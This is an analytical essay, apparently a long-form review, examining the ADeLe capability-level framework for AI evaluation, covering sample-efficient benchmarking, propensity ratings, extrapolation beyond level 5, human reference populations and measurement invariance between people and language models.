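Demand profiles help most when the sample is very small. The clearest gain is with a 1% sample of Humanity's Last Exam, where the difference of 1.8 points is about three times its standard error. There, the group averages alone had an error of 4.2 points, and adding the 16 curves reduced it to 3.5. This is modest evidence that separate curves for each dimension are informative about newer models, even on questions that GPT-4o would mostly fail.

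On single benchmarks, Scales++ was often no better than random selection. With 2% of the items, a random sample gave a smaller error on four of the six leaderboard benchmarks and the same error on a fifth. The worst case was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where Scales++ was off by 13.2 points and a random sample by 9.8. Some of these samples are tiny (16 items for TruthfulQA), so the figures are noisy.

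Bean and colleagues emphasise that their method, Scales++, needs much less setup than methods based on item response theory, which need results from about 300 other models. Random sampling needs no setup, however, and on the leaderboard, a random 0.5% of the items gives a smaller error than the 0.25% chosen by Scales++. Doubling the random sample from 0.25% to 0.5% adds about 72 items per model, whereas Scales++ needs 458,544 ratings before the first test. If every call to a language model costs the same, as the researchers assume, evaluators would have to test more than 6,400 models before Scales++ became cheaper than doubling the random sample. The Lite version avoids most of this setup, rating the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes, but its advantage over random sampling is less consistent.

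### Do propensities improve the predictions?

A system's behavioral tendencies can also make it fail an item that it is capable of solving. For example, it may answer a question confidently when the correct response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a co-author of the ADeLe preprint, describes extending the rubrics to these tendencies, called propensities, as especially promising for AI safety research.

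The February 2026 paper *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* tested whether propensities improve predictions of success. The researchers used 360 questions about short texts, half of them answerable from the text and half not. They instructed ten models to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident, and trained assessors to predict which questions each version would get right. One assessor received the 18 ADeLe demand levels. Another also received a rating of how the question relates to ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about.

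The additional rating raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for the overcautious models, from 0.673 to 0.689 for the neutral ones and from 0.670 to 0.689 for the overconfident ones. These gains are small for a set of questions chosen to make this propensity matter. The researchers also added ratings for extraversion, risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, most of which should be irrelevant here. This changed the averages by between −0.014 and +0.004, so ratings that carry little useful information can change the average by nearly as much.

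A second experiment used six ADeLe benchmarks that were not designed to test propensities, including law-school admission questions and logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. The ratings covered extraversion, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism. Across 12 models, they raised AUROC by only 0.0015 on familiar benchmarks, which could easily be chance. On withheld benchmarks, the average gain was 0.019, and AUROC rose for ten of the 12 models.

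The gain on withheld benchmarks has a reported *p*-value of 0.0068, so a result this strong would be rare if the ratings made no difference. But the test treats the 12 models as independent, although they belong to four families and answered the same questions. If the ratings happened to fit one or two of the six benchmarks well, predictions for most of the models would improve together. Repeating the experiment on all 20 ADeLe benchmarks would show whether the gain is general.

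In both experiments, the assessors received propensity ratings of the questions but not the models' measured propensities, so the results don't show whether knowing that a model is risk-averse, for example, would improve predictions of its success. The paper includes a formula that could be used to make such predictions. It gives the highest probability of success when the model's propensity lies within the range that the item allows. Combining this formula with the one for capability levels would give a prediction based entirely on a model's profile.

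## Do the levels hold for newer models and for people?

ADeLe computes a system's capability levels from that system's answers alone, so evaluators could compare models from different years if the battery had enough items that are hard for the newest ones. It currently has too few. It is also unclear what a level means in human terms, because only a rule of thumb connects the levels to the share of people who succeed.

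### Scores that depend on other models

In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team explained why factor analysis can give different results for each generation of AI systems. If nearly all models of one generation have a capability, or almost none do, it explains none of the differences in their scores, and no factor for it appears. Spatial reasoning, for example, might show up as a factor only during the few years when some models have it and others don't.

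The post makes a similar objection to an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses item response theory to place many models on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.5. These scores depend on which models and benchmarks are included. A score of 162.5 also doesn't describe any task the model can do, whereas each ADeLe level up to 5 comes with examples.

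The objection is a little too strong. If one ability explained all the results, changing the collection of benchmarks would alter only the scale's zero point and unit, and fixing two models' scores would correct for that. But benchmarks measure several things, so adding programming tests can also change the distances between models, and sometimes their order.

ADeLe levels also depend partly on other models. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks that were hard for models of about GPT-4's strength, and a battery built around another generation of models could give the same system a different profile. All the benchmarks were public by December 26, 2024, so later models may have been trained on the questions and answers. This would raise their levels without any gain in capability, and the atypicality ratings would not reflect this exposure because they were made before it.

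### Levels above the top of the scale

Some of the strongest models in the original study have levels above 5, although the battery has no item rated above 5. To find the level at which such a model would succeed half the time, we have to extend its curve past the last data point.

Suppose a model solves 88% of the items at level 4 and 80% at level 5. A logistic curve through these two points falls to 50% at level 7.3. If the model had solved 77% at level 5, the curve would reach 50% at level 6.5, and with 83% it would do so at level 8.9. The anchor at level 20 hardly constrains this estimate, because all three curves have fallen to about 1% or less by then.

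ADeLe fits the curve to up to five points, which steadies it somewhat. But if a model solved every item, any steep curve that stays near 100% up to level 5 and reaches zero by level 20 would match the data, so the model's level could be 6 or 18.

Some dimensions also have very few items at level 5. The table, based on the ADeLe Team's charts, gives the number of items in some of the dominant slices.

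| Dimension | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 1,260 | 4,140 | 1,390 |
| Logical reasoning | 906 | 1,864 | 337 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 647 | 546 | 51 |
| Volume | 235 | 286 | 48 |
| Identifying relevant information | 634 | 762 | 23 |
| Attention | 1,322 | 322 | 19 |

If a model solves 10 of the 19 attention items at level 5, its true success rate could plausibly be from 32% to 73%. The fit gives this point only 19% of the usual weight, which limits the effect of a lucky result but makes the curve depend even more on easier items.

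The top level also means "5 or above", so a rater who thinks an item deserves a 7 has to give it a 5. If many items rated 5 are really harder than that, models will fail more of them than they would of true level 5 items, and the curve will fall too early. This would make strong models look weaker than they are.

Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the present rubrics and adding a second set, from 5 to 10+, for items that the first set rates 5+. They think a single 0 to 10 scale would be too hard for people and models to apply. For new items, they suggest less adversarial versions of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Bean and colleagues have already used GPT-4o to rate the exam's questions on 16 of the rubrics, so hard items are available, but the existing scale can't separate hard items from extremely hard ones.

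In May 2026, the project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still showed version 1.0, with an invitation for other researchers to add levels and dimensions. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint, and asks for help with newer versions. Epoch's index depends on other models, but it does cover many of the recent ones.

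### Twenty-one models over time

A 2026 analysis used ADeLe profiles of 21 language models, including the original 15, to see how capabilities have changed. The analysts merged the 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted each model's level against its release date. For each group, they fitted a straight line through the models that equalled or beat all earlier ones.

The line fitted well for every group except attention. Both the line and at least one model had passed level 5 in all ten groups, and the analysts saw no sign of a plateau. The result for volume is the easiest to interpret because, on most of that scale, each level represents ten times as much working time as the level below. A steady rise in level therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Level 5 on volume corresponds to at least 16 hours of work for a competent person.

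The data support a large and broad improvement, but they are weaker evidence that progress was steady. A series of records can never go down, and it often looks fairly straight over a few years. The most recent points also lie above level 5, where their height depends on an extrapolated curve, so a plateau or an acceleration there could easily go unnoticed. The analysts also say that a straight line cannot capture a change of pace.

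The profiles come from text questions without tools, and some model families are missing, notably Claude. Adding the missing models could raise the record at any given date but not lower it, so the true frontier may have been higher than the chart shows. The slope could become steeper or shallower, depending on whether the added models were early or late.

### What a level says about people

Levels are meant to show how rare success is among people. If a share *p* of the world population can solve an item, the simplest formula for its level is

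*L* = −log₁₀(*p*)

An item that one person in 100 can solve is then at level 2, and each further level means a tenth as many people succeed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* uses this formula in one place and a version that adds half a level in another. The ADeLe preprint's rule of thumb, that one person in 10^(*l*−1) succeeds at level *l*, adds a whole level. The table shows the difference.

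| Formula | Solved by 1 in 10 | Solved by 1 in 100 | Solved by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log₁₀(*p*) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| −log₁₀(*p*) + 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| −log₁₀(*p*) + 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues also give a more exact definition, in which 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people should contain at least one person who solves the item. For groups of 100, about 3% of people must be able to solve it, which matches the middle row.

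The choice between these formulas doesn't affect comparisons between dimensions, because it moves every level by the same amount. But it does change the share of people who can do a task at a given level. At level 4, that share is one in 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000, depending on the formula.

The size of the world's population also limits the scale. By the simplest formula, a task that only one living person could do is at about level 9.9, so the top of the proposed 5-to-10+ rubrics would need some other basis.

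### Estimating how the whole world would answer

Nobody has given test questions to a random sample of humanity, so *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* uses language models to adjust existing human results to estimate how such a sample would score. These results include scores from PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests, and ICAR, a free collection of cognitive ability tests. The researchers left out items that need a picture.

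| Source | Who took the test | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR | Nearly 97,000 people in the main sample, about 75% of them in the US | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, from a cohort aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

In one PISA question, pupils have to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% answered correctly. The researchers gave five language models the question, this percentage and a description of the pupils. They asked the models what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, considering people's age, schooling, health and how much they have forgotten since school. They used 27 wordings of each prompt.

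To check the method, they gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the men or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was known. The table compares the models' errors, in percentage points, with the errors from using the subgroup's rate unchanged.

| Test and measure | Unchanged rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, average error | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
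| ICAR, correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TIMSS, average error | 12.9 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| TIMSS, correlation | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On ICAR, the models clearly reduced the error. On TIMSS, three of the five models increased it, and all five correlated less with the true rates than the unchanged rates did. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the figures for unchanged rates are averages over separate groups, while the models' figures pool all the groups. On PISA, the models' average errors were between 8.7 and 11.2 points, but there is no figure for unchanged rates to compare them with.

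Even a perfect result here would not show that the method works for humanity as a whole. Each subgroup was part of the full sample, so its rate partly determined the full sample's rate, and everyone in both had taken the same test. Going from 15-year-olds in school to everyone alive is a much larger step, because the world's population includes toddlers, adults who never went to school and people with dementia.

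The five models differed widely on that step. On ICAR, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates of the world's success rate differed from the test takers' actual rates by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The study treats these gaps as errors, although the world's success rate should differ from the sample's. Even so, the two models' estimates must have been at least 17 points apart on average. On TIMSS, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 were at least 36 points apart.

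Average errors in percentage points are also a poor measure of accuracy at the higher levels. An error of 3 points hardly changes the level if the true rate is 50% and a model estimates 53%, but it shifts the level by 0.6 if the true rate is 1% and the model estimates 4%. At level 5, where one person in 100,000 should succeed, even the large UK Biobank sample would contain only one or two people who could solve the item. Human tests of this size can therefore anchor the lower levels but not the higher ones, which matter most for strong AI systems.

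The researchers also sorted countries by how well the estimates matched the TIMSS results. The correlation was about 0.59 in one group, which included the US, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They take this as proof that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows.

This conclusion goes too far. Sorting countries by performance will always produce a better and a worse group, and the countries in the worse group here have little in common culturally. The two groups' average errors were also similar, at about 14 and 15 points. Still, the result is a serious problem for world estimates, because the method seems to work best for English-speaking countries, which contain only a small part of humanity and whose results need the least adjustment.

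### Are the steps the same size on every scale?

If the ADeLe levels followed the original rule, each additional level would make success ten times rarer on every dimension. The researchers tested this by rating the human test items on the ADeLe rubrics and plotting the levels implied by the world estimates against the rated levels. The slope *m* of the line gives the base *B* = 10^*m*, how many times rarer success becomes with each level. The last column shows how many times rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 5.

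| Dimension | Base | How much rarer success becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 10,000 times |
| Volume | 32 | 1 million times |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 times |
| Abstraction | 3.2 | 100 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 9 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times |

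If these bases were right, the same level would mean very different things on different dimensions, and moving from level 1 to level 5 would be a huge gain in attention but a small one in spatial reasoning. The researchers conclude that current AI systems' lead over people in knowledge, relative to most other capabilities, is larger than the original levels suggest.

I would not rely on the exact figures, though.

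Each line is fitted to at most five averages. The line for mind modelling sloped the wrong way, probably because of a lack of items at levels 3 and 4. Taken literally, the line for spatial reasoning implies that at most about 3% of people can solve a level 1 item, yet the rubric's examples at that level include judging whether a plate lying on a book is stable.

Rating errors would also flatten the lines. If half of the variation in the ratings on a dimension were noise, the slope would be about half as steep, and a true base of 10 would look like a base of 3.2. Some of the low bases may therefore come from unreliable ratings rather than from steps that are too small.

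### A simpler anchor

The analysts who plotted the 21 models had access to the study's data but considered extrapolating to all of humanity too unreliable for now. They instead compared the models with schoolchildren, using 183 TIMSS questions for 13-to-14-year-olds and the international average success rate on each.

They defined a hypothetical pupil who solves every question that at least 20% of real pupils solved and fails all the others. They calculated this pupil's ADeLe profile from those successes and failures, much as they would for a language model, and did the same for a median pupil. The data were good enough for seven of the ten groups of dimensions, and language models overtook the stronger pupil in all seven in 2023 or 2024.

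The analysts place this pupil at roughly the top 20%, but real pupils are less consistent. If a fifth of pupils solve each of two unrelated questions, only about 4% solve both. A pupil who solves every question of this kind is probably well above the 20% cutoff, which makes the finding that models have overtaken this pupil more convincing.

However, the pupil's levels may have the same ceiling as the models', because a school test for this age presumably has few questions at levels 4 and 5. The comparison also doesn't include adults or specialists, whom a company would usually want as its reference.

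### Is an item equally hard for a person and an AI system?

Even a perfect human anchor would leave a further question open. A test has measurement invariance if test takers with the same capability have the same chance of solving an item, whichever group they belong to. For people and AI systems, this means

*P*(success | capability, person) = *P*(success | capability, AI system)

This condition fails when a person and a model have the same level but different chances of success. A model that knows far more chemistry than most people doesn't violate it, because the model has a higher level. Suppose a person and a model each solve half of the quantitative items at level 3, so both are at level 3. The person might solve 80% of the word problems and 20% of the long multiplications, while the model does the reverse. Their shared level would not predict how either does on a test of only word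 problems.

Some evidence suggests that the same things make tasks hard for people and language models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites earlier experiments with sums, anagrams and other simple tasks, in which language models failed more often on tasks that people found harder. These results support the idea that tasks rank similarly in difficulty for both, but invariance also requires people and models to have equal chances of success at equal levels.

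The slopes for people and models agree on two dimensions. For both groups, success falls steeply as the attention level rises, and the spatial level predicts success poorly. The agreement on the spatial level may only mean that both sets of items are unsuitable for testing spatial reasoning, since both exclude pictures. The human slopes come from language models' estimates, so they are not independent evidence about people.

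The study does not always separate what is difficult for models from what is difficult for people. It explains the high base for volume by saying that longer contexts are much harder for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But the base describes estimated human success, and people may fail long tasks for other reasons, such as tiredness or lack of time.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers have human success rates for several hundred items with ADeLe ratings, and they could give the same items to language models. If, among items with the same demand profile, the ones people find hardest are often the easiest for models, the rubrics are missing something that affects difficulty differently for people and models.

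### Whose everyday knowledge?

Invariance can also fail between groups of people. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all taxonomies of capabilities are "culture-laden". They note, for example, that executive functions, such as planning and self-control, may be a more valid concept in some cultures than in others.

The problem is clearest for everyday knowledge, because the rubric refers to "a given society" without naming one. A rater in India could give a question about the rules of cricket a low level and a rater in Finland could give it a high one, and both would have followed the instructions.

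Using the whole world as the reference population settles the matter, but a question's level can then reflect the size of a country's population rather than the question's difficulty. Suppose everyone in Iceland, and nobody else, knows the answer to a question about an Icelandic holiday. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants, so roughly one person in 20,000 worldwide can answer, which puts the question at level 4.3 by the simplest formula. A similar question about an Indian holiday would be at about 0.8 because India has far more people, even though neither question is hard for anyone who grew up in the country concerned.

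The world estimates have two acknowledged limitations. Large countries such as India and China could dominate the reference population, and including babies and people with cognitive decline makes "human level" easier for AI systems to reach. For everyday knowledge, rating each item for adults in a named society would be more useful. A company that wants a chatbot for Icelandic customers needs to know whether the chatbot can answer questions that every Icelander can, even if few people worldwide can.
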